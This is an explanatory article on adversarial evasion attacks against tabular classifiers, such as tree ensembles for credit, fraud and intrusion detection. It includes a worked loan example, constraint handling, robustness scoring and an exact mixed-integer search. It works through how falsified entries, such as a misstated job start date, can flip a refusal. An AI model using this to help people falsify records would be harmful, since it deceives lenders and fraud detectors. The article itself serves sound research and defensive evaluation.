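# Explaining adversarial attacks on tabular data

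## What it means to attack a model that reads tables

An adversarial attack on tabular data deliberately changes entries in a structured record so that a machine-learning model reaches a different decision about it. Banks use such models to grant or refuse credit, payment firms to catch fraud, hospitals to support diagnosis, and network operators to spot intrusions. The change can be very small. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fraud detector that lets a payment through once its amount goes from 100 to 101 euros.

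Each row of a table is a record, such as one person, one payment or one network flow. Each column, also called a feature, holds one attribute, and columns differ in kind. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a table of loan applications in which marital status and employment type are categories, income is a number with a lopsided distribution, and the entry for previous loans may be missing. A classifier is a model that takes a record and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "grant" or "refuse". It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold, both learned from past records with known outcomes.

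*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by the US standards institute NIST (2025), distinguishes evasion from poisoning. In evasion, the attacker alters a record that a finished model then scores, while in poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from. Adversarial records are a form of evasion. Researchers evaded spam filters this way in 2004 and image-recognition networks in 2013. Work on tabular data came later. Dyrmishi and colleagues credit a 2019 workshop paper with first drawing attention to it, and by 2025 they had found 53 studies to review.

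### Trees, forests and boosting

Many models that read tables consist of decision trees. A tree is a set of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as "utilisation is above 60". A record starts at the first test and takes the branch that matches its value at each test until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, call this route the prediction path. Their ensemble adds up the leaf numbers from all its trees and assigns one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is not.

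A random forest grows each tree independently on a random resample of the records, then averages their outputs. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosting. An average is a sum divided by a constant, so one analysis covers both methods.

Every test compares one column with one threshold, so the thresholds divide the space of possible records into boxes. The score is constant inside each box and can jump at the boundary between boxes. This leaves no slope for an attack to follow, and most attacks designed for images rely on one.

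### A loan model small enough to compute by hand

An invented lender uses a model that reads three columns and consists of three decision trees. U is credit utilisation, the percentage of available credit the applicant is using (standard deviation 20 points across applicants). M is the number of months in the current job (standard deviation 24), and Q is the number of recent credit enquiries (standard deviation 2).

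- Tree 1 adds 0.6 if U is above 60, and otherwise −0.4.
- Tree 2 adds 0.5 if M is under 12, and otherwise −0.3.
- Tree 3 adds −0.2 if Q is 3 or less. If Q is above 3, it adds 0.4 when U is above 50 and 0 when it is not.

A total above 0 means refusal. The applicant has U = 62, M = 11 and Q = 4, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. Two thresholds on U, one on M and one on Q divide the space into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 boxes.

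| U | M | Q | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | under 12 | 3 or less | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | grant |
| 50 or less | under 12 | above 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 50 or less | 12 or more | 3 or less | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | grant |
| 50 or less | 12 or more | above 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | grant |
| above 50, up to 60 | under 12 | 3 or less | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | grant |
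| above 50, up to 60 | under 12 | above 3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | refuse |
| above 50, up to 60 | 12 or more | 3 or less | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | grant |
| above 50, up to 60 | 12 or more | above 3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | grant |
| above 60 | under 12 | 3 or less | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | refuse |
| above 60 | under 12 | above 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **1.5** | **refuse (the applicant)** |
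| above 60 | 12 or more | 3 or less | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | refuse |
| above 60 | 12 or more | above 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | refuse |

A high score does not mean that a record is far from a reversed decision. The applicant has the highest score this model can produce, 1.5, and is refused. Lowering utilisation by two points and adding one month in the job gives the record (60, 12, 4), which scores −0.3, and the lender grants the loan. Those two edits move the score through three quarters of its range, which runs from −0.9 to 1.5.

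Real ensembles have far too many boxes to print. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained phishing detectors on 48 columns. The random forest has 200 trees, each up to 12 tests deep, and the XGBoost model has 200 trees, each up to 6 tests deep.

### When an altered record counts as adversarial

Write x for the original record and x′ for the altered one, c for the classifier's decision, d for a distance between records, ε for the budget (the largest distance allowed) and A for the set of valid records, meaning those that could exist. Then x′ is an adversarial record for x if

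c(x′) ≠ c(x), d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and x′ belongs to A.

Kantchelian and colleagues use only the first condition and look for the x′ that minimizes d. The set A comes from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, a 2019 workshop paper by Ballet, Renard and colleagues, which Dyrmishi and colleagues credit. In its scenario, a bank customer facing refusal enters false information that must still look credible to an expert, who would notice an age below zero. An attack can look for the smallest change that works, or it can fix a budget and look for any change within it that works. *TabAttackBench* calls the first kind unbounded and the second bounded.

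Definitions differ on whether the model's decision on the altered input is compared with the true label or with its decision on the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the version most common in work on images, in which the altered input must receive a label other than the true one. For a loan, the true label is whether the applicant would have repaid, which nobody finds out after a refusal. Under this definition, a record the model already got wrong also qualifies without any change. Comparing the model's decisions on the original and altered records avoids both problems.

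However, a reversed decision need not be a mistake. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) note in a footnote to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that "adversarial" means only that the input meets the attacker's criterion, and that the new decision may make perfect sense to a person. Someone who really has 60 per cent utilisation and a year in the job submits the same record as someone who lied about both, so the model cannot tell them apart.

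### How far is far

Four distances are in common use, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe the sort of change that each one favours. L0 counts the changed columns, so it favours few changes of any size. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so it favours changes that are both few and small. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it favours small changes spread across more columns. L-infinity is the largest single change, so every other column can change by up to that amount without increasing the distance. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) follows earlier work on trees in using L-infinity to define adversarial examples. For columns that hold only 0 or 1, L1 equals L0, and L-infinity is 1 however many of them the attacker changes.

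Units matter as much as the choice of distance. Besides (60, 12, 4), the record (60, 11, 3) also reverses the refusal, with a score of −0.1. One record changes U by two points and M by a month; the other changes U by two points and Q by one enquiry. In raw units the two are exactly as far from the applicant on all four distances. But a month is next to nothing on a column that varies by 24, and one enquiry is half a standard deviation. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore divide each change by the column's standard deviation in their measure of sensitivity, so that a change to a narrow column counts for more. The same division separates the two loan records:

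| Distance, in standard deviations (L0 is a count) | (60, 12, 4) | (60, 11, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Rajhans and Khawarev set their largest budget at 0.3 standard deviations per column, measured by L-infinity. On the loan model, that lets U change by up to 6 points and M by up to 7 whole months. The limit for Q is 0.6 of an enquiry, but enquiries come in whole numbers. A budget that looks the same for every column therefore doesn't let Q change at all, and (60, 11, 3) is out of bounds.

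A claim that a model is robust means little without a stated distance measure. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) cites a case in which training against L0 changes made a tree ensemble weaker against L1 and L2 changes.

### What the attacker can see

NIST defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. For the loan model, an attacker needs only the three trees to read the answer off the table. White-box attackers can follow a gradient or, for a tree ensemble, give its thresholds to a solver. A black-box attacker can only submit records and see the model's outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters.

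How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the applicant's score. Lowering U to 60 takes it from 1.5 to 0.5, raising M to 12 takes it to 0.7, and lowering Q to 3 takes it to 0.9, so each trial shows how much changing that column helps. With label-only access, which NIST calls decision-based, all three trials return "refused". No change to a single column reverses this decision, so an attacker who tries one column at a time learns almost nothing. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also uses "label-only" for the case where the attacker sees a ranking of the top few labels, but with only two labels, a ranking gives no more information than the decision.

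Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they use because older terms such as "oracle" do not convey that information. They also include the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute, and submits the result to the real model.

Which of these is realistic depends on the person. A bank's own auditor can have access to the trees, while an applicant gets only a yes or no per application and can't apply many times. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with under 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a web service but far too many for someone filing loan applications, each of which would probably add to Q. The white-box case is still worth testing because it is the worst case.

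### Why a table needs other displays than an image

An altered picture needs little explaining because readers can look at it and judge the change themselves. Brendel and colleagues print theirs with a map of the differences, which they had to scale up to make visible. In their 2024 paper, He and colleagues apply the same attack to a photograph of a sleeping koala and a record from a diabetes dataset. The koala looks untouched, but the changed numbers in the record are immediately obvious.

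Tampering is harder to catch than that side-by-side comparison suggests, because a loan officer sees only the record the applicant submitted. Even with both records, the officer could notice that 62 has become 60 without understanding the significance of the change.

Whether a change to a value in a table is small depends on how much the column varies, which the value alone does not show. Whether the change is plausible depends on the other columns and on knowledge of the field. Ballet and colleagues observe that columns are not interchangeable in the way pixels are, and that most people can tell when a picture looks wrong but need expertise to tell when a record does. A small distance does not make a change plausible. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a single change by L0, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, but it describes a different applicant, whom a lender might rightly refuse.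 *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) shows a gradient attack on the Adult dataset whose outputs visibly depart from the original distribution, because a limit on distance preserves neither the correlations between columns nor the boundaries between categories.

Whether a change is decisive also depends on the model's thresholds. Moving U from 62 to 60 takes a full point off the applicant's score, but an equal move from 60 to 58 has no effect because it crosses no threshold. A useful display has to show the column's spread, the rules and the thresholds next to the values.

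### Who needs the explanation

NIST addresses its guidelines to people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. A developer wants to know which test produced the reversal, and whether the training data support a full-point jump at 60 per cent utilisation. An auditor cares less about one applicant than about how many lie this close to a threshold, and under whose rules. Fraud and security analysts are more exposed because they use explanations to sort alerts, and Rajhans and Khawarev stress that an attack can disturb the explanation as well as the decision.

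NIST's list does not include the person whose record the model scores. A refused applicant has the clearest interest in knowing which entries counted and whether they were correct. But an explanation that helps applicants see what to improve also shows dishonest ones what to falsify.

### The order of work

The first step is to set rules for which columns may change, to what values, within what budget and with what access to the model. Without these rules, the search that follows could return a record with a negative age. The display then shows the altered record beside the original and may add attributions, such as the SHAP values that Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) worked out for forests and boosted trees in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. These attributions need their own check before anyone relies on them. The last step is to decide whether the result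 matters. Whether a lender should worry that a change of two points and one month turns its firmest refusal into a loan is a question about lending that calculation can't settle.

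## Deciding which altered records count as realistic

How realistic an attack is depends on the set of valid records it must stay inside, which someone has to define. The record (60, 12, 4) reverses the loan refusal, but the three trees contain no information about whether anyone could submit it. That depends on who supplies each value, whether utilisation can fall while the balance stays the same, and what the change would cost. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered, at least to some extent, whether their altered records could exist. Only 13 covered all three constraints that the review distinguishes: which columns may change, which values each may take, and how columns must agree with one another.

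### Columns the attacker controls

Nobody can alter a date of birth or a blood group, and 33 of the 53 studies protect such columns, usually by masking them so the attack cannot change them. The share of columns that can be edited varies widely between datasets. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) had a domain expert mark the editable columns. The expert chose 109 of 115 in a dataset of Twitter users, 45 of 74 in intensive-care records and 9 of 23 in records of video streaming.

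A mask can also be too strict. Five of the studies allow changes only to columns that have little to do with the behavior of the record's subject. This keeps the altered records believable, but it also narrows the search for attacks and can make a model look safer than it is.

For the loan model, suppose the lender gets the applicant's balance, credit limit and enquiries from a credit bureau and takes the job's start date from the application form. The applicant can then lie about M but not about U or Q. A simple mask also doesn't record the direction of honest changes. Months in a job can only increase, and old enquiries drop out of the count only as time passes.

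### Ranges, whole numbers and categories

Limits on the values in a single column are the easiest to write down, and 38 studies apply them. The usual methods are rounding and clipping, which replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit.

Failing to round whole-number features can understate the change needed to reverse a decision. Suppose the lender accepts an applicant at (50, 11, 3) with a score of −0.1. A search that treats Q as continuous can report that 3.1 enquiries reverse the decision, since 3.1 is above 3 and the score becomes 0.1. That is a change of 0.05 standard deviations. But 3.1 rounds back to 3, so the lender still accepts the applicant. The smallest real change to Q is one enquiry, or 0.5 standard deviations, so treating Q as continuous makes the record look ten times closer to refusal than it is.

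Categories need more care because most models can't read values like "employed" or "retired" directly. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it may produce invalid records with 0.5 in two columns or 1 in three. Itzhakev and colleagues avoided this by using label encoding, which represents each category as a number in a single column, so an altered record can have only one category at a time. But label encoding also imposes an order that doesn't exist, in which category 4 counts as closer to 5 than to 1.

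### Columns that depend on one another

Only 28 studies deal with relations between columns, and the loan example shows why these relations are hard to handle. The applicant owes 3,100 on a limit of 5,000, so U, the balance as a percentage of the limit, is 62. If an attack changes U to 60 but not the balance or the limit, anyone who divides the balance by the limit will find the error. A genuine 60 requires a balance of 3,000 or a limit of about 5,167, which the card company would have to grant.

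The exact remedy is to alter the raw data and recompute the dependent columns. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) did this for card payments at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. A fraudster chooses a payment's amount, time, card and apparent location. The detector also uses about 250 columns that experts engineered from the raw data, many of them from payment histories. For example, payments on a card might total 1,200 over the last hour, including 100 from the payment under attack. If the fraudster cuts that payment to 50, the hourly total becomes 1,150.

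Working in the other direction is much harder. If an attack raises a card's count of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12, someone must then find seven other payments to move into that window, and moving them changes the totals of every other group they belong to.

Even this method is partly approximate. Moving a payment in time changes which other payments fall in each window, and recomputing every window was too slow. Melo and colleagues estimated the results instead, using a table of hourly averages for busy groups, such as a large merchant's customers, and regression models for small ones. They dropped the columns they could estimate only badly, after checking that the detector did about as well without them.

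Sometimes the raw data are missing, as in the intensive-care records that Itzhakev and colleagues used. These contain codes from a clinical scoring system, but not all the measurements behind the codes. For each of four such columns, they trained a regression model on unaltered records to predict its value from the other columns. Whenever the attack changed a record, they replaced the old value with the model's prediction. The method works only if someone already knows which columns are dependent and those columns don't depend on each other. It also returns a typical value, which may not be the correct one. For example, a regression could put the applicant's utilisation at 61 when division gives 60.

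Where nobody has written the rules down, a program can look for them in the data. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, mine what database researchers call denial constraints. Each one is a list of conditions that can't all hold at once for any two records. For two loan applicants r and s, one such constraint would be

not (limit of r = limit of s, and balance of r > balance of s, and U of r < U of s).

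If two people have the same credit limit, the one who owes more can't have the lower utilisation. The mining program allows a small share of violations because real tables contain mistakes.

The attack has two steps. First, TabPGD, a gradient method that Ben-Tov and colleagues adapted to tables, searches for a change that misleads the model while respecting each column's type and range. Then a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, moves the result to a record that obeys the mined constraints, using some heuristics to keep the decision reversed. The constraints are meant to exclude records like the one in their phishing example, a web page where all the links are empty but 20 per cent of them lead to other sites.

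A set of constraints lacks soundness if it allows impossible records, and lacks completeness if it excludes records that do occur. For example, if no young applicant in the training data has a high limit, a mined rule may declare such people impossible, which makes the constraints less complete. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that denial constraints balanced soundness and completeness better than the logical rules that Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier learned from data using an algorithm by Valiant.

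That earlier work also reported that constraints made attacks much less successful, and concluded that constraints protect the model. With the same kind of constraints, TabPGD produced valid reversals 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 60 per cent previously. So at least part of the apparent protection was due to weak attacks. The evidence covers three datasets and two neural-network designs, and TabPGD would not work on the loan model's trees because it needs a gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has since used CaFA to keep altered records valid in tests on three tables.

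Most studies that enforce relations explicitly still use hand-written rules (14 of the 19 in the review), while the other 5 extract the rules from data. Thirteen studies take another approach in some form, mostly by training a generative model on real records and relying on it to learn the relations. This seems unreliable, as Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99 per cent of the records from such generators broke the constraints.

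### What a change costs

A valid record may still take too many resources for an attacker to bother creating it. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and scored the resources each kind of change requires, with the scores adding up to 100.

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
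| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

Changing the payment amount has a drawback for the fraudster either way, because a smaller payment brings in less money and a larger one risks getting the card blocked. A budget of 30 rules out a new card, which was among the most effective changes. Even random search fooled the detector in 20 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the budget.

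Melo and colleagues then retrained the detector with altered payments mixed into its data. They measured how much fraud it caught while wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of honest payments. Retraining prevented a drop of about 30 per cent under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original detector did no better than guessing, while the retrained ones remained effective. However, retraining reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4 to 7 per cent. These results depend on the price list, which Melo and colleagues call illustrative, and on a dataset that outsiders can't inspect.

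CaFA uses no interviews and instead combines the largest change, in standardised units, with the number of columns changed. This measure works on any table, but its units mean little to the person making the changes. For example, (60, 12, 4) involves two columns and a largest change of 0.1 standard deviations, which for the applicant means 100 in cash and a month without the loan.

### What a reviewer would notice

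A change can be possible and cheap and still catch a loan officer's eye. Just 11 of the 53 studies consider plausibility, and they don't agree on what it means. Ballet and colleagues start from the idea that an expert checks some columns more closely than others, so an attacker should make changes where nobody is looking. Their attack, LowProFool, measures how perceptible a set of changes r is by

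d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖ₚ,

where v holds a weight for each column, ⊙ multiplies each change by its column's weight, and p selects the kind of distance, such as L1 or L2. The search minimises

loss(x + r, t) + λ d(r).

The first term falls as the model's prediction moves towards t, the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how heavily perceptible changes count. After each step, the program clips every column to the range seen in the data. At the end, it keeps the record with the least perceptible changes among those that reversed the model's decision.

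Ballet and colleagues tested this on neural networks for four credit datasets and compared LowProFool with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest change of any kind. LowProFool succeeded on 86 to 97 per cent of records and DeepFool on nearly all. LowProFool's changes were on average 1.7 times as large, but less perceptible by the weighted measure on every dataset. On the German credit data, for instance, the average weighted size was 0.039 for LowProFool and 0.076 for DeepFool. But LowProFool's changes are hard to call imperceptible on the Australian credit data, where the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance from a record to its nearest real neighbour.

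However, no expert looked at any of these records. Ballet and colleagues weighted each column by the strength of its correlation with the outcome, as a proxy for expert attention. They also treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped columns with unordered categories.

In the loan example, the ranking of the altered records depends on the weights. Measured in standard deviations, dropping an enquiry, as in (60, 11, 3), is a change 12 times as large as adding a month, as in (60, 12, 4). The measure therefore ranks (60, 12, 4) ahead unless the officer's weight on M is more than 12 times the weight on Q. Both records change utilisation, because this model refuses everyone above 60 per cent.

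Itzhakev and colleagues replace the imagined expert with two automated tests. The first, feature-space coherency, checks whether an anomaly detector flags the altered record. They train a separate detector for each class and use the one for the class the model assigns to the altered record. An altered loan application that the model now approves would have to look normal among approved applications, which is harder than looking normal among all applications. The second test, interpretation stability, uses SHAP values, which divide the model's score among the columns. A record fails if any column's SHAP value lies outside the range found in unaltered training records of the assigned class.

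Results on the first test depended heavily on the attack. With a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent, one detector flagged 95 to 97 per cent of the intensive-care records altered by the Boundary Attack, a label-only method from image research. It flagged only 20 to 30 per cent of those altered by HopSkipJump, a later method of the same kind. Attacks that transferred from a substitute model were almost never detected on the streaming data. The size of the L2 change did not reliably predict detection, since some records with small changes were still detected.

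The SHAP test was more erratic. It flagged every record from the Boundary Attack for one model of the Twitter data, but only 0.1 per cent for one model of the intensive-care data. Passing either test shows only that a record looks ordinary. An application might well pass both even if its stated utilisation is two points off the value calculated from its balance and limit.

Some researchers reject judging plausibility this way. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Gressel and colleagues think we should look at the original object, such as the web page, because a large change in a computed column may correspond to nothing a person would see. And when a machine clears payments without human review, no one is there to notice a change.

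### Attack or recourse

A refused applicant may instead be honest and want to know how to get the loan. The steps a person can take to obtain a better decision are called recourse. Finding them takes the same search as an attack, except that the rules differ. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that Deutch and Frost had already argued for respecting constraints when searching for counterfactuals, which are altered records meant to explain a decision.

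| What the applicant may do | Lowest U, highest M needed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay down debt only | U of 50 or less, M = 11 | 0.1 | refuse |
| Misstate the job's start date only | U = 62, M of 12 or more | 0.7 | refuse |
| Pay 100 and wait a month | U = 60, M = 12 | −0.3 | grant |
| Pay 100 and claim a twelfth month | U = 60, M = 12 | −0.3 | grant |

Paying down debt doesn't help on its own. Once the balance reaches 2,500, the score is 0.1, and clearing the rest doesn't change it. Paying 100 and waiting a month works if the applicant makes no new enquiries and borrows nothing more that month. The applicant could also produce the same record immediately by paying 100 and lying about the start date.

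There is a good case for treating attacks and recourse separately. An attack, as usually defined, should not change the true label. For example, a disguised malicious file is still malicious. Six of the 53 studies check for something like this. With recourse, an applicant who actually reduces their debt and stays longer in their job may become a better risk, and if so, the model's prediction should change. If a lender trained its model to ignore such changes to make it more robust, it would reject applicants who had made the improvements it asked for.

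Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite view from Kireev and colleagues, who argue that the threat is real whenever an adversary gets the desired result with a feasible record, even if the record's true label has changed. This argument has some force in lending, where some applicants are neither fully honest nor plainly dishonest. Someone might pay off 100 of debt the day before applying and borrow it again the day after. Every figure on the application would be true, but the lender would face the same risk as if the debt had never been repaid.

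I don't expect any distance measure to distinguish an attack from recourse, since the distance is the same in both cases. They differ in whether the values are true and whether the improvement lasts, which the lender has to check outside the model. It makes sense to run the search twice, once over the values applicants could falsify without detection and once over the changes they could honestly make.

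### How constraints change a robustness score

The choice of rules can determine whether a model appears robust. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. This tool attacks a model in several ways and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. They tested it on a network-intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a boosting program. The detector reads four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. Before any attack, it classified 99.3 per cent of the 1,000 test records correctly.

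AURORA's charts of the State category make invalid records easy to spot. For each state, they show the smallest, largest and average value in its one-hot column, and how many records have that state. In valid data, every value is 0 or 1, the averages add up to 1, and the counts add up to the number of records. After HopSkipJump ran without constraints, the largest value was 247,739, the average for every state was above 700, and the counts for 1,000 records added up to more than 8,000. Another chart shows the number of changes to each state. A record that switches state changes two columns, so there should be at most 2,000 changes in total, but the attack made far more.

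With constraints, the values stayed between 0 and 1 and the averages again added up to 1. But the charts also show altered records with states that no clean record in the sample had, such as those labelled CLO and URH. Such a record passes every check on its encoding, but an intruder may not be able to produce it, because the state of a connection also depends on the machine at the other end.

HopSkipJump changed the model's decision on 81.8 per cent of records without constraints and on 42.9 per cent with them. AURORA then gives less weight to records that lie too far from the original. A record within the allowed distance T counts in full. If a record exceeds T by x, its weight falls steadily as x grows, reaching 0.1 at x = T, and beyond that it is T / (20(x − T/2)). For unconstrained HopSkipJump the distance was 147.22 and T was 4.03, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and reduces the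 81.8 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The constrained figure stays at 42.9 per cent.

The final score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate of attacks that aim for a particular label (here, "harmless"), the adjusted share of changed decisions, and the relative loss of accuracy. The worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each percentage. Silva and colleagues report 13 for the set of attacks suited to tables and 73 for the original, unconstrained ones, and both follow from their results. The middle column below is a recalculation without one attack, A2PM.

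| | Suited to tables | The same, without A2PM | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success, adjusted | 84.53 | 48.3 | 0.14 |
| Changed decisions, adjusted | 89.20 | 42.9 | 0.12 |
| Loss of accuracy, not adjusted | 88.62 | 42.3 | 81.07 |
| Average | 87.45 | 44.5 | 27.11 |
| Worst-case score | **12.55, or 13** | **55.5** | **72.89, or 73** |

A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changes numbers within observed ranges and swaps in combinations of categories that occur in the data. All three figures behind the 13 come from A2PM, which has no counterpart in the unconstrained set. Adding constraints to the same image attacks therefore explains only the fall from 73 to about 56, and the further fall to 13 comes from using a better attack.

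The score of 73 is strange because nearly all of the 27 lost points come from the drop in accuracy, which AURORA doesn't adjust for distance. The points are therefore lost to records it has already classed as unrealistic. Discounting those records in the accuracy drop as well would raise the score to about 99.9. A high score here means that the attacks failed to produce anything realistic, and Silva and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence of safety.

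Their constrained versions of the image attacks also apply the rules only after the search finishes. Rounding a record and forcing it into one category can push it back across the boundary, and some records aimed at "harmless" did end up with other labels. An attack that followed the rules at every step might find reversals that these attacks missed, so 42.9 per cent is a lower bound. Silva and colleagues propose such attacks as future work.

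The tolerance is also generous. It allows a distance of 2 for each categorical column, which is what switching one category adds, plus a little for the numeric columns. With two categorical columns, an attack can replace both the protocol and the connection state without penalty. The typical distance for constrained HopSkipJump was 4.0, the same as two switches would give.

One of the results for the constrained Boundary Attack must be a mistake. The share of changed decisions is listed as 9.4 per cent before the adjustment and 10.2 per cent after it, but the adjustment can only lower the share. The accompanying table of decisions shows 94 changes in 1,000 records, so 9.4 is correct. The error doesn't affect the worst-case scores, which are based on other attacks.

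Silva and colleagues used four columns, which is few for an intrusion detector, partly to keep the computation manageable. A small table also has few relations between columns that an altered record could break, and AURORA's validity checks cover none of them. For example, the checks would accept a connection reset under a protocol that has no resets.

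## Finding adversarial records for tree ensembles

Once the rules for valid records are set, we can search for an adversarial record. For the loan model, this takes a few minutes by hand. The model grants the loan in six of its 12 boxes, and the table lists the record nearest to the applicant's (62, 11, 4) in each of those six.

| Nearest record that gets the loan | Score | Change in U, M and Q (standard deviations) | Largest change |
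|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 12, 4) | −0.3 | 0.10, 0.04, 0 | **0.10** |
| (60, 11, 3) | −0.1 | 0.10, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (60, 12, 3) | −0.9 | 0.10, 0.04, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (50, 12, 4) | −0.7 | 0.60, 0.04, 0 | 0.60 |
| (50, 11, 3) | −0.1 | 0.60, 0, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (50, 12, 3) | −0.9 | 0.60, 0.04, 0.50 | 0.60 |

Every row changes at least two columns, and the nearest adversarial record is (60, 12, 4).

Listing every box soon becomes infeasible. A model with 48 columns and only ten thresholds on each has 11^48 boxes, or about 10^50.

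### No slope to follow

Gradient attacks, the standard tool against neural networks, calculate how the score responds to a tiny change in each column and then move every column in the direction that helps the attack. A tree ensemble's score is constant inside each box, so a tiny change usually has no effect. The applicant's score stays at 1.5 as utilisation falls from 62 to 60.01, so the slope at 62 is zero and doesn't reveal the drop at 60.

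Tree ensembles lack usable gradients, but this stops only attackers who need them. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for network-intrusion detection, treats the lack of gradients as a strength and a reason to add XGBoost to a pool of detectors that mostly do have usable ones. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then measured how much each of 100 images had to change before a model switched its answer. The boosted trees and the random forest switched their answers after the smallest changes on all four distance measures, although they misclassified at most 0.25 per cent of the test images.

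The figures for the trees are exact minimums, while those for the neural network are the best that an attack could find, so the network may be less robust than it looks. However, the linear models also have exact figures, and they were more robust than the trees.

### The exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues got their exact figures by turning the search into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers exist for it. The loan model is small enough to write out in full.

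Threshold variables show which side of each threshold the altered record is on. Each is 0 or 1:

- p₁ = 1 if U is 50 or less
- p₂ = 1 if U is 60 or less
- p₃ = 1 if M is under 12
- p₄ = 1 if Q is 3 or less

Leaf variables show which leaf the record reaches. Tree 1 has a₁ (worth 0.6) and a₂ (−0.4), and Tree 2 has b₁ (0.5) and b₂ (−0.3). Tree 3 has c₁ (−0.2), c₂ (0.4, for U above 50) and c₃ (0, for U of 50 or less). The constraints are:

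- p₁ ≤ p₂, because a utilisation of 50 or less is also 60 or less.
- a₁ + a₂ = 1, b₁ + b₂ = 1 and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1, so that the record reaches one leaf per tree.
- a₂ = p₂, b₁ = p₃ and c₁ = p₄, which tie the leaves to the test at the top of each tree.
- c₃ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − c₂, which does the same for the lower test in Tree 3.
- 0.6a₁ − 0.4a₂ + 0.5b₁ − 0.3b₂ − 0.2c₁ + 0.4c₂ ≤ 0, which requires the lender to grant the loan.

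The four threshold variables have 16 possible settings. The first constraint removes the four in which U is at most 50 but greater than 60, leaving the 12 boxes.

The program minimises the distance. Lowering U to 60 adds 0.1 standard deviations and lowering it further to 50 adds another 0.5, so U contributes 0.1p₂ + 0.5p₁. M contributes (1 − p₃)/24, and Q contributes 0.5p₄. The L1 distance is the sum of the three. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable b, requires each of the three contributions to be no larger than b, and minimises b. The solution has p₂ = 1 and the other threshold variables at 0. With these values, a₂, b₂ and c₂ equal 1, the score is −0.3, and b = 0.1.

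When a record has to end up strictly beyond a threshold, there is no smallest change. For example, a value of 60 per cent that has to exceed 60 could rise to 60.1, 60.01 or something even closer. Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 in such cases, so whole-number columns still need rounding.

Validity rules can be added as constraints. For example, if K one-hot columns encode one category, and each has a variable that equals 1 when its column holds 0, those variables must add up to K − 1. An analyst protects a column by fixing its threshold variables. If a loan applicant can't change U, the analyst fixes p₁ and p₂ at 0. The solver then reports that the loan program has no solution, which proves that no combination of M and Q would get the applicant the loan.

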